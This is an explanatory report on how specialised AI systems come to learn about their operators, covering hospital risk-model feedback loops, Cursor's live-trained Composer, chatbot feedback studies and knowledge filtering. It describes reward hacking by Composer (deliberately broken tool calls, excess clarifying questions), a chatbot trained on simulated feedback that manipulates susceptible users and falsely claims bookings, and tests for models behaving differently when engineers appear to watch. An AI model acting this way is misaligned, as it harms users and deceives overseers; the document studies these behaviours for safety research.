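The factory with the camera might train a system on notes its five inspectors type about doubtful castings. A privacy guarantee for five people needs as much noise as one for five million, but there is far less data to outweigh it. Suppose the system has to learn how many inspectors work through lunch. For a ρ of 0.2, the noise added to the count must have a standard deviation of about 1.6. That would be negligible in a count of millions, but with five inspectors the answer would be wrong by more than one about half the time.

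A keyboard company would consider this a failure, but a developer who wants the system to know little about its operators would want it. However, the inspectors' notes also contain what the system needs to learn about castings, and the noise hides that too. The method works better if most of the training data come from elsewhere, such as thousands of other factories. The system can then learn about castings from all of them, while the noise hides what any one inspector contributed.

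Operators also contribute far more often than keyboard users. A phone in Brazil joined at most two rounds in 2,000, but the same five inspectors might supply notes for every update. If the system received a new noisy count each day, the average of 100 days' counts would typically be wrong by only about 0.16. By then the total ρ would have reached 20.

The guarantee is weaker for habits that the whole team shares. The ρ for a group of k people is k² times the ρ for one person, so 0.2 for each inspector becomes 5 for all five, and ε becomes about 26. If they all approve castings more readily on Friday afternoons, the system may be able to learn that even when it can't learn any one inspector's habits. It could also learn about an inspector from line workers' notes, which the guarantee for her own notes doesn't cover. To protect her fully, the factory would have to treat every record she influenced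 as part of her data, and it would run into the problem Yudkowsky described, that most facts are linked to many others.

A developer could still use differential privacy to set a lifetime limit for each operator. With a total ρ of 2.0, the system could train on an operator's data ten times at 0.2 each or a hundred times at 0.02 each. The smaller value would raise the standard deviation of the noise on a count from 1.6 to 5. Once the total is used up, the developer has to stop training on that person's data or accept a weaker guarantee. Deleting old notes wouldn't restore any of the total, because the limit applies to everything the system has already released, but a new inspector would start with the full 2.0.

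## Hospital risk models retrained on clinicians' decisions

The clinicians who use a hospital risk model also oversee it, since they can overrule its scores, and they produce most of the data it learns from. The model estimates how likely a patient is to die, to return soon after going home, or to stay for a long time, so that staff can watch some patients more closely. It uses data from the electronic health record, where doctors and nurses enter diagnoses, order tests and prescribe drugs. Although the model's task is purely medical, the record therefore contains information about the staff as well as the patients.

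### When a doctor orders a test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to compare how well the result of a laboratory test and the time a doctor ordered it predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 types of test for which they compared the two. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4 per cent survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0 per cent of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4 per cent of those with an abnormally high one. The normal result at night was a worse sign because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. When a normal count came less than a day after the previous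 test, 78.9 per cent of patients survived, compared with more than 95 per cent when an abnormal count came at least a year after the previous one.

A 4 am blood test may show only that the patient is in hospital, not that a doctor is worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained only part of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Whether a test is routine or prompted by concern, its hour reflects what the staff do, and a model can use it without any information about why they do it.

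### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes without any measurements of the patient. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The records contained no test results, vital signs or clinical notes. For example, they showed that someone had ordered a troponin test, which helps to detect a heart attack, but not what the test found.

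The researchers compared three sets of inputs. The first was demographic: age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance. The second added details available at admission, such as where the patient had come from and the admitting doctor's specialty. The third added every charge from the first calendar day. The table compares models given the third set (the billing models) with published models that had full records. As with the recommenders, AUC is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, here by placing a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the full-record models' advantage over guessing the billing models reproduced.

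| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records | Share of the advantage reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The billing models had about 120 pieces of information per admission, according to *Behind the paper*, an account of the study, while the full-record models had about 217,000 per patient.

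The two groups of models weren't tested on the same patients. The full-record models came from a study of 216,221 patients and were tuned separately for each of two hospitals, whereas one billing model per outcome covered all 973 hospitals. If a patient arrived at 11.30 pm, the billing model had half an hour of data and the full-record model had 24 hours. These differences probably held the billing models back.

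Other features of the study make it weaker evidence about staff than the table suggests. The billing models also used age and insurance, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that demographic and admission details alone captured most of the signal. They couldn't tell which charges reflected a doctor's judgement and which were routine. The scores for death are also further apart than they look, because an AUC of 0.89 means 11 pairs in 100 are ranked wrongly, compared with 5 at 0.95.

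The result also does not show that the full-record models relied on staff decisions. A doctor orders a troponin test because the patient has chest pain, so the order and the measurements contain much of the same information. A model with access to both could use either.

Another experiment suggests that models learn to read doctors' decisions. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general model, even though the general model had trained on far more admissions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same order can mean different things in different contexts, which makes a doctor's thinking harder to infer from a mixture of cases. They think this could also explain why hospitals have to retrain models developed elsewhere, since doctors' habits differ between hospitals more than diseases do.

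### X-rays that identify the hospital

An X-ray is a more direct record of the body than a list of orders, but it also contains traces of how staff work. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of three American hospital systems a chest X-ray came from (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and for 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai in New York. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify an NIH image from most single regions of it.

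Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai images came from the emergency department or the wards. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

The researchers trained these networks to identify the hospital or department, so their success shows only that the images contain that information. To test whether a network trained to detect pneumonia would use it, Zech and colleagues varied how common the disease was in the training images from each hospital. When 5 per cent of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from the third, in Indiana. When they raised the figure to 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and lowered it to 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the first two hospitals and fell to 0.641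 in Indiana.

When the hospital helped to predict the disease, the network had learned to use it as a clue, just as the factory camera would learn to use the inspector's orange glove. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the second case.

### What retraining adds

The researchers trained all of these models on past records, made before any clinician had seen a score. Live data also reflect how staff respond to the model, so retraining on them changes its estimates. Suppose 1,000 patients share a pattern of blood pressure and laboratory results, and 400 of them would die under ordinary care. The first version of a model, trained on old records, estimates their risk at 40 per cent and alerts the staff to all of them. The staff watch these patients more closely and save 100 of the 400.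 The new records show 300 deaths among the 1,000 patients, so a second version trained on those records estimates the risk at 30 per cent.

If the hospital issues alerts only above 35 per cent, the second version gives no alert for these patients. The extra monitoring stops, and deaths return to 400 in every 1,000. A third version, trained on these deaths, returns to an estimate of 40 per cent. The disease stays the same throughout, and the estimate changes only because staff either act on an alert or don't receive one.

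Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call such a change in the recorded outcome a label inversion and point out that it happens because the model works as intended.

The staff's reaction can also raise the estimate. A doctor who believes a false alarm may give a patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient may die. If this happened to half of the 600 patients who would otherwise have survived, 700 of the 1,000 would die, and the next version would estimate a risk of 70 per cent. The same illness could therefore produce a score of 30 or 70 per cent, depending on how the staff responded to the first version.

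### Simulations of the loop

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the second kind of reaction with 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the patient's record from survival to death with a probability that represented how much doctors trusted the model. The researchers then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

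When doctors trusted the model completely, its false alarm rate kept growing with successive updates. In one comparison, a model trained on two years of data and never updated outperformed one that the researchers updated every year. Without the simulated reactions, the updated model performed better.

The updating method made a large difference. False alarms rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the newest batch, as online updating does, and slowest when each update included the original training records. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapts quickly to changes in the record system.

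A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem in one of the models, a logistic regression. The model ranked patients in nearly the same order after each update, so its AUC stayed stable while more and more survivors crossed the alarm threshold. False alarms rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis.

Vaid and colleagues simulated successful treatment using records of about 130,000 patients at two hospital systems. They defined an effective intervention rate as the share of correctly predicted bad outcomes that staff then prevent, so a rate of 0.05 means one in 20. They divided the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each, with the prevented deaths recorded as survivals. They set the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 90 per cent of deaths.

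At a rate of 0.05, one round of retraining lowered the AUC for death from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all the rounds, specificity was 0.48 at this rate and 0.41 at a rate of 0.5, compared with 0.60 when the model had no effect on care. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. In the version published in 2023, retraining reduced specificity by 9 to 39 per cent, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

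This is a large effect for such a low rate, and may be partly due to another assumption. The simulation also turned 1 per cent of correct predictions of survival into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because their scores were low. In a unit where one patient in ten dies, that would change about as many records as preventing 5 per cent of the predicted deaths. The added deaths are among patients who looked safe, so the model has to raise many more alarms to keep catching nine deaths in ten.

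Staff reactions to one model can also change the data used to train another, even if the second model has never issued an alert. In a second simulation, staff used predictions of acute kidney injury to protect patients, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When staff prevented half of the predicted injuries, 185 of those patients survived, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Patient records don't show which outcomes an earlier model influenced unless someone has logged that influence.

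The researchers in both studies chose how staff would react, so the results measure the effect of retraining given that reaction, but not how often real staff react that way. Hospitals do have reasons to retrain. Vaid and colleagues cite a sepsis-detection model that went out of use after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient population. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a study of UK heart surgery from 2012 to 2019, which found strong evidence that five models for predicting surgical risk got worse over time. But suppliers must follow the approval rules for medical devices when they change a model, so not every hospital model can be retrained at will.

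### A trace of the staff or a model of them

In the first example, the second version's estimate of 30 per cent is the 40 per cent risk from the illness multiplied by 0.75, the share of deaths that the staff didn't prevent. The model stores only the product, so a reader couldn't tell whether the staff had done well against a deadly illness or had done nothing about a milder one. The staff's behaviour has affected the model's parameters, but the model doesn't separately predict what they will do. Similarly, a model that links a troponin order to a risk of death can't predict what would lead a doctor to order the test.

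Length of stay is different, because a stay usually ends when a doctor decides to discharge the patient. A model that predicts long stays is therefore partly predicting staff decisions. It contains a small operator model, but one that covers only how staff behave on average.

Additional inputs could also make a trace of clinicians' decisions more specific. A model given the time of day as an input might learn that the same pattern carries a 28 per cent risk by day and a 38 per cent risk at night. Part of that difference could reflect how often staff respond to alerts at each time. One remedy that Vaid and colleagues tested adds an input that directly records whether staff acted on an earlier prediction. It helped in some simulations, but the models came to rely on it too heavily and did worse on later patients.

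The other remedy was to leave out patients whose care a prediction had changed. This keeps the staff's reactions out of the training data, but also removes many of the patients who were most at risk. Adam and colleagues also found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best, almost as well as removing only the false labels. A developer who wants a system to know little about its operators is better off leaving these patients out, even where the extra input would make predictions equally accurate.

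A trace makes predictions wrong when staff change their habits, but it doesn't help a system choose outputs for their effect on staff. An operator model could help with this if training rewarded such effects. Ordinary retraining rewards only agreement with recorded outcomes, which already exist when training starts, so the new version can't improve its training score by influencing anyone.

In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a false alarm that doctors believe becomes a correct prediction in the record. A hospital that ran several models at once and kept the most accurate would therefore accidentally favour models whose predictions the staff made come true. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of selection between copies produced programs that gave up immediate reward for a larger reward later. The chosen model might still not represent doctors at all, just as the pricing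 table did not represent rivals.

The hospital models mostly hold traces of clinicians' behaviour, which is still more than they would hold if the argument from narrowness were right. Any system can learn about its overseers from their oversight, but a hospital model also learns about clinicians from ordinary care, even when nobody is reviewing the model.

### Comparing a model with one trained on staff actions

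Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using their scores as a baseline, since a model meant to guide doctors should do better than one that has learned only from what doctors did. A developer could use the same comparison to find out how much of a system's performance could come from learning what its operators do.

The developer first divides the inputs into staff actions, such as ordering a test or referring a patient, and instrument measurements, such as the test result. The timing of an order counts as a staff action. The developer then trains four models on the same patients and tests them on the same set of new patients. Suppose they score as follows.

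| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age and other background details | 0.70 |
| Background and staff actions | 0.86 |
| Background and measurements | 0.84 |
| All of these | 0.90 |

Staff actions alone reproduce 0.16 of the 0.20 that the full model gains over background details, or 80 per cent. But measurements alone reproduce 0.14, so much of the information is in both groups, and only 0.06 of the full model's score depends on having the staff actions. To find out how much the full model uses them, the developer could shuffle those inputs between patients and see how far its score falls. The comparison by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues in the table above has no separate background model, so age and insurance count towards the billing models' share.

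It is hard to hide from a prediction model which tests staff ordered. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, researchers trained a separate model to fill in the results of tests that patients hadn't had. Some information about which tests staff had ordered still reached the prediction model, so they ran control analyses to measure how much it contributed.

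The comparison has to be repeated for each new version, because a model may come to depend more on staff actions as it retrains. The comparison also does not detect staff reactions that affect the model through patients' outcomes. The fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the first example would occur even if the model's only inputs were blood pressure and laboratory results.

To detect that kind of change, a hospital needs to know which patients the model affected. Adam and colleagues propose testing whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises after its release. In their simulation, a model trained on 1,000 patients started with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the rate had barely changed when the test detected the loop after 440 new patients. With only 100 training patients, the test detected the loop after 40 new patients, but the false alarm rate had already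 risen to 25 per cent. Successful treatment would lower the share of deaths that the model had predicted, so a hospital would have to look for changes in both directions.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions. A hospital could use this log to leave those patients out of the next round of training. The log would also record in detail how individual clinicians respond to the model, so the hospital would have to keep the log out of the model's inputs and external memory.

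## A coding model retrained on its users' reactions

Programmers who use a coding assistant judge it directly by keeping, changing or deleting what it writes, whereas clinicians affect a hospital model's training data mostly while doing other work. Cursor, the company whose Tab model learns from use several times a day, has extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands. The programmers who use Composer are also its operators, since they direct it and correct its work, and so are Cursor's engineers, who decide how to score that work.

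Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). This is the company's own account, and it includes no sample sizes.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is ordinarily trained in simulated coding sessions. Engineers can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but find it much harder to simulate the programmer, whom Jackson and colleagues call "the person who oversees and directs its actions". Live training uses real people instead. The argument from narrowness assumes that a specialised system gets little data about the people who oversee it, but Cursor adopted live training partly to get more of that data.

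The editor records how programmers respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from their sessions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the scores haven't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle also keeps the training data current. Data from an older version would describe the behaviour of a different model, and training on them would be more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps.

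This is periodic retraining at very short intervals. Each version is fixed, so someone could examine it, as Drexler wanted, but the examination has to fit within the five hours.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor used A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
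| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two figures could have improved even if the model's work did not. Users may have kept edits because they didn't look at them closely, and sent fewer annoyed messages because complaining didn't help. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits applies here, since approval is weaker evidence of quality once a system has trained on it.

### What the model knew already

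Like the legal model LegalOne-8B, Composer has narrow skills but probably kept the broad knowledge of the general model it came from. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a language model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 was built the same way.

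This case can therefore show what live feedback adds to a system that already knows a lot, but not how a narrow system gains broader knowledge. The pricing tables and hospital models are better evidence of that, as are language models built without certain knowledge, which further training may restore. In addition, the live-training figures are for Composer 1.5, which may have started from a different model.

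Coding sessions contain much more than approval and disapproval. Composer 2's input includes recent files and the user's past messages, and the model can search the rest of the codebase. Before releasing each new version, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts although two had succeeded. The file is called executeScoringRollout, and since a rollout is one run of a model on a task, it probably helps to score such runs.

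If sessions like this entered the live training data, Composer would be training on the code of its own scoring system. Cursor says it keeps the benchmark tasks out of training. A company that wanted its model to know little about its builders would also have to keep out everything else its engineers did in the editor.

### Two gaps in the scoring

To use a tool, Composer writes a command, known as a tool call, in a set format. If the format is wrong, the tool doesn't run. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

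Cursor doesn't give its reward formula in this account, but an invented one shows how this could happen. Suppose success scores +1 and failure scores −1. On one kind of hard task, valid attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time, so their average score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so other responses, including broken calls, become more likely, even though training never rewarded a broken call. On an easy task with a 90 per cent success rate, the average is +0.8 and training makes valid attempts more likely, so the finished model breaks its calls mainly on hard tasks.

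Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented example, a broken call now scores −1, lower than the −0.4 for trying.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edit to score. For example, if an edit scores +1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user rejects it, and a question scores 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance is below one half.

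Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward meant that the model still had an incentive to ask however rarely it edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had left this alone. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the rate, but they don't describe the modification. In the invented version, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make editing the better choice whenever the chance of acceptance was at least 40 per cent.

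Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing contradicts it, whereas real users want their work done and complain. But users' annoyance can correct a model only if the scoring system records it, and Cursor lost users' reactions to broken calls when it discarded the examples containing them.

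The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a recommender system, similarly argues that users' own reactions are harder to exploit than a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs. In live tests, training on reactions raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for the reward model. That shows an advantage in engagement, but not that reactions are harder to exploit, because an exploit can raise watch time too.

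Simulated training also had side effects at Cursor. Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using no tools except the terminal, and the team sometimes added rewards to counter these behaviors.

### What an exploit requires

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first exploit and broke its calls deliberately, which suggests that it had a plan. The mechanism above works without a plan. The model has to respond differently to hard and easy tasks, but it doesn't need information about who discards the examples or why.

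The engineers' choices still affected the weights. Someone who studied Composer's behaviour could have guessed that Cursor was discarding invalid calls, just as someone who knew the medicine could have guessed from the hospital model's 30 per cent estimate that staff were acting on alerts. With an operator model, Composer could also predict what the engineers would do next, such as noticing a falling edit rate and changing the reward. Neither exploit depended on that prediction, and both stopped increasing its reward once the engineers acted.

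Composer could have such a model anyway, because its training text covered how software teams work. The two incidents are consistent with what we would see whether or not it has one. Experiments on chatbots show more clearly how feedback can teach them to distinguish between people.

### Manipulating only some users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then updated the chat model.

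In one setting, simulated users described problems such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender sorted its users in a similar way.

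Invented ratings show why aiming at a few people pays. Suppose sound advice earns 8 from ordinary users and 4 from susceptible ones, while encouragement earns 2 and 9. With 2 per cent susceptible, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.02 |

The chatbot gains from encouraging someone only if the probability that the person is susceptible is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. That probability starts at 2 per cent, so the chatbot needs a cue about 59 times as common among susceptible users as among others. If half the users were susceptible, a cue 1.2 times as common would be enough.

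The cue can be arbitrary. In the main experiment, the chatbot received notes on each user's character, which described susceptible users as easily convinced. Williams and colleagues then ran variants in which half the users were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in giving susceptible users' favourite colour as red and the others' as blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than when the notes described people as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another variant, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and in 20 per cent of those with the rest.

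Standard tests had trouble detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Adding safety data improved test scores but reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. In a separate task where the booking tool always failed, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of booking.

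The monitoring that detected Composer's excess questions would probably have missed behaviour this selective. If a model edited in 60 per cent of its replies and then stopped editing for 2 per cent of users, the overall edit rate would fall only to 58.8 per cent.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, whose ratings came from prompts telling them how to react. They argue that a model usually can't target individual paid annotators, because it has no information about which of them will judge its reply. A coding assistant doesn't have that limitation, because the programmer who judges an edit usually also wrote the request.

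### Hearts and goodbyes

Later research used reactions from real people, though it didn't test for targeting. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta's chatbot, whose users mark only about one reply in a thousand with a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained a larger chat model to score well on it and on two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

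A live test compared three versions, with at least a million prompts each. Giving hearts a low weight in training raised the share of replies with hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a higher weight raised it by 28 per cent. Hearts are so rare that the first figure is still imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. Cursor's measures probably involve more common events, so they could be more precise, but nobody outside the company can tell without the sample sizes.

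The chatbot trained with the higher weight also started ending conversations for no reason. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Saying goodbye therefore predicted approval, as the inspector's glove predicted a cracked casting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The way their makers scored replies led the chatbot to ask too few questions and Composer to ask too many.

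Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. This isn't evidence that the model had learned which users were vulnerable, because people already gave hearts most often in emotional conversations and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Han and colleagues note that it is especially hard to find out what such training has taught a model, because users, not researchers, define the reward.

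### Reading a chatbot's model of its user

Researchers can also look inside a model for information about the person it is talking to. In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained knowledge probes on an open chat model, Llama-2-Chat, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal state. They displayed the results on a dashboard where users could see and change how the model represented them. *What gives you away*, a forum post that replicates the probes, describes how a model that represents a user as poor may leave out more expensive flights when they ask about travel.

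Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the published accuracies, between 94 and 98 per cent, neither establish nor rule out that the model represents users' attributes. In Garg's test, a simple classifier given only short sequences of words or letters from the conversations, with no access to the model's internal state, was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers had used role-played conversations written to reveal the attributes, so the text alone was enough to identify them.

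Garg therefore proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The useful figure is

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In another study that Garg reanalysed, probes trained on one set of sentences to separate true statements from false ones scored 0.97 on a different set, where the words alone gave a floor of only 0.49. With the ceiling set at 1, the probes recovered 94 per cent of the headroom between floor and ceiling (0.48 ÷ 0.51), whereas the user attributes had hardly any headroom to recover.

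Changing the internal state is a stronger test than reading it. Chen, Wu and colleagues also changed the chatbot's internal state, and its answers changed, according to *What gives you away*. Garg's method doesn't test for such effects. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to turn a model's internal state into a statement of what it believes about its user. The decoders outperformed asking the model directly, worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internal state. A developer who only questioned a system could therefore underestimate what it knows about someone.

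*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines the stereotypes behind such inferences, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another way to extract the inferences.

### Testing for knowledge of the builders

Cursor could use similar methods to test whether Composer learned anything about the engineers as it learned its exploits. It would need to compare a version saved before live training with one saved when the exploits were most common. Both would contain the general model's knowledge of software companies, so any difference between them would come from the training in between.

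In the first test, both versions work on hard tasks in a sealed copy of the coding environment. Half the time, the project files include a note that the engineers' scoring program skips any reply that changes only comments. Neither version has trained with this gap in scoring, so a habit of breaking tool calls doesn't help here. The researchers could count the replies that change only comments.

| Version | Without the note | With the note |
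|---|---|---|
| Before live training | 1% | 3% |
| After, if it learned only a habit | 1% | 3% |
| After, if it learned to use facts about scoring | 1% | 15% |

The rise from 1 to 3 per cent in the first row is the note's effect on a general model without live training. A much larger rise after live training would suggest that the model had learned to look for and use information about how its builders score it. This would help it predict the engineers, though it would be less than a full model of them.

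The second test keeps the task the same but varies whether the session appears to come from a customer or from a Cursor engineer reviewing the model. A policy fitted only to the gap would break its tool calls according to how hard the task was, whoever the user seemed to be. If it broke them less often when an engineer seemed to be present, it would be using information about its operators. Given the favourite-colour result, testers should also vary less obvious signs, because a model could rely on a repository's name, the time of day or a turn of phrase.

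For the third test, Cursor could train a probe on the model's internal state to predict whether a session belongs to one of its own engineers, and a simple classifier to predict the same from the session's text. If the classifier scored 0.85 and the probe 0.91, the probe would have closed 0.06 of the 0.15 gap between the classifier and a perfect score, or 40 per cent. If the version from before live training gave the same result, live training probably hadn't added to this knowledge.

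None of these tests could show that a version knew nothing about its builders, since testers might not have tried the right cue. The tests would also have to run automatically, because one that took a whole day would cover about one version in five.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A company's version would learn from far fewer people, so the same reviewers would appear in its data repeatedly. As in the chatbot example, a weaker cue can be enough when the people worth singling out are more common. If one lenient reviewer handled half of a company's edits, a weak clue to who was reviewing could be enough for the model to learn to treat that person differently.

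## Language models built without a body of knowledge

Unlike Composer, some language models start out ignorant of a subject by design. Researchers keep text about the subject out of the initial training data, then measure how much the model learns about it from later training. They have mostly chosen medicine, viruses and knowledge related to biological weapons, because they want models that the public can download but can't easily misuse. Their measurements suggest how long a model's ignorance might last while it learns from live data.

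### Leaving a subject out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. They tested the models on published facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

Their filter used a list of 6,178 scientific terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and a simple text search was enough to clear about 92 per cent of web documents this way. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it labelled harmless. Even the version that needed the most computing used less than 1 per cent as much as training did.

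In a labelled test set, the list flagged 98 per cent of the documents on the subject, but around half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The strict filter therefore also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

It was also hard to test whether the models lacked the knowledge. The standard benchmark offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the answers. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 and built a second test of 1,076 questions. In that test, the model assigns a probability to each of the four answers without seeing the others, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

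| Training text | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter, then the milder one in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above the level of guessing on the first test, but at or barely above it on the second. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The models may also have kept a little knowledge that helped only when they could compare the answers.

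The researchers also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject to the training text. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers think even false text may have made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests. Learning after deployment might likewise raise a model's score on a subject without teaching it correct facts.

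Filtering whole documents misses single sentences in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, replacing medical ones with a blank marker while trying to preserve what the models learned about biology. The largest model they trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model did as well as one trained on unfiltered text with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

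The effect grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. They also expect the method to work on text about how people test and monitor AI systems, including honeypots, which are situations staged to catch misbehaviour. Filtering out that text would come close to filtering out an operator model, but they haven't tried it.

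### How much later training brings a subject back

O'Brien and colleagues next trained their filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. That was more than ten times the training that models with other safeguards withstood, but only about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion tokens in the original training.

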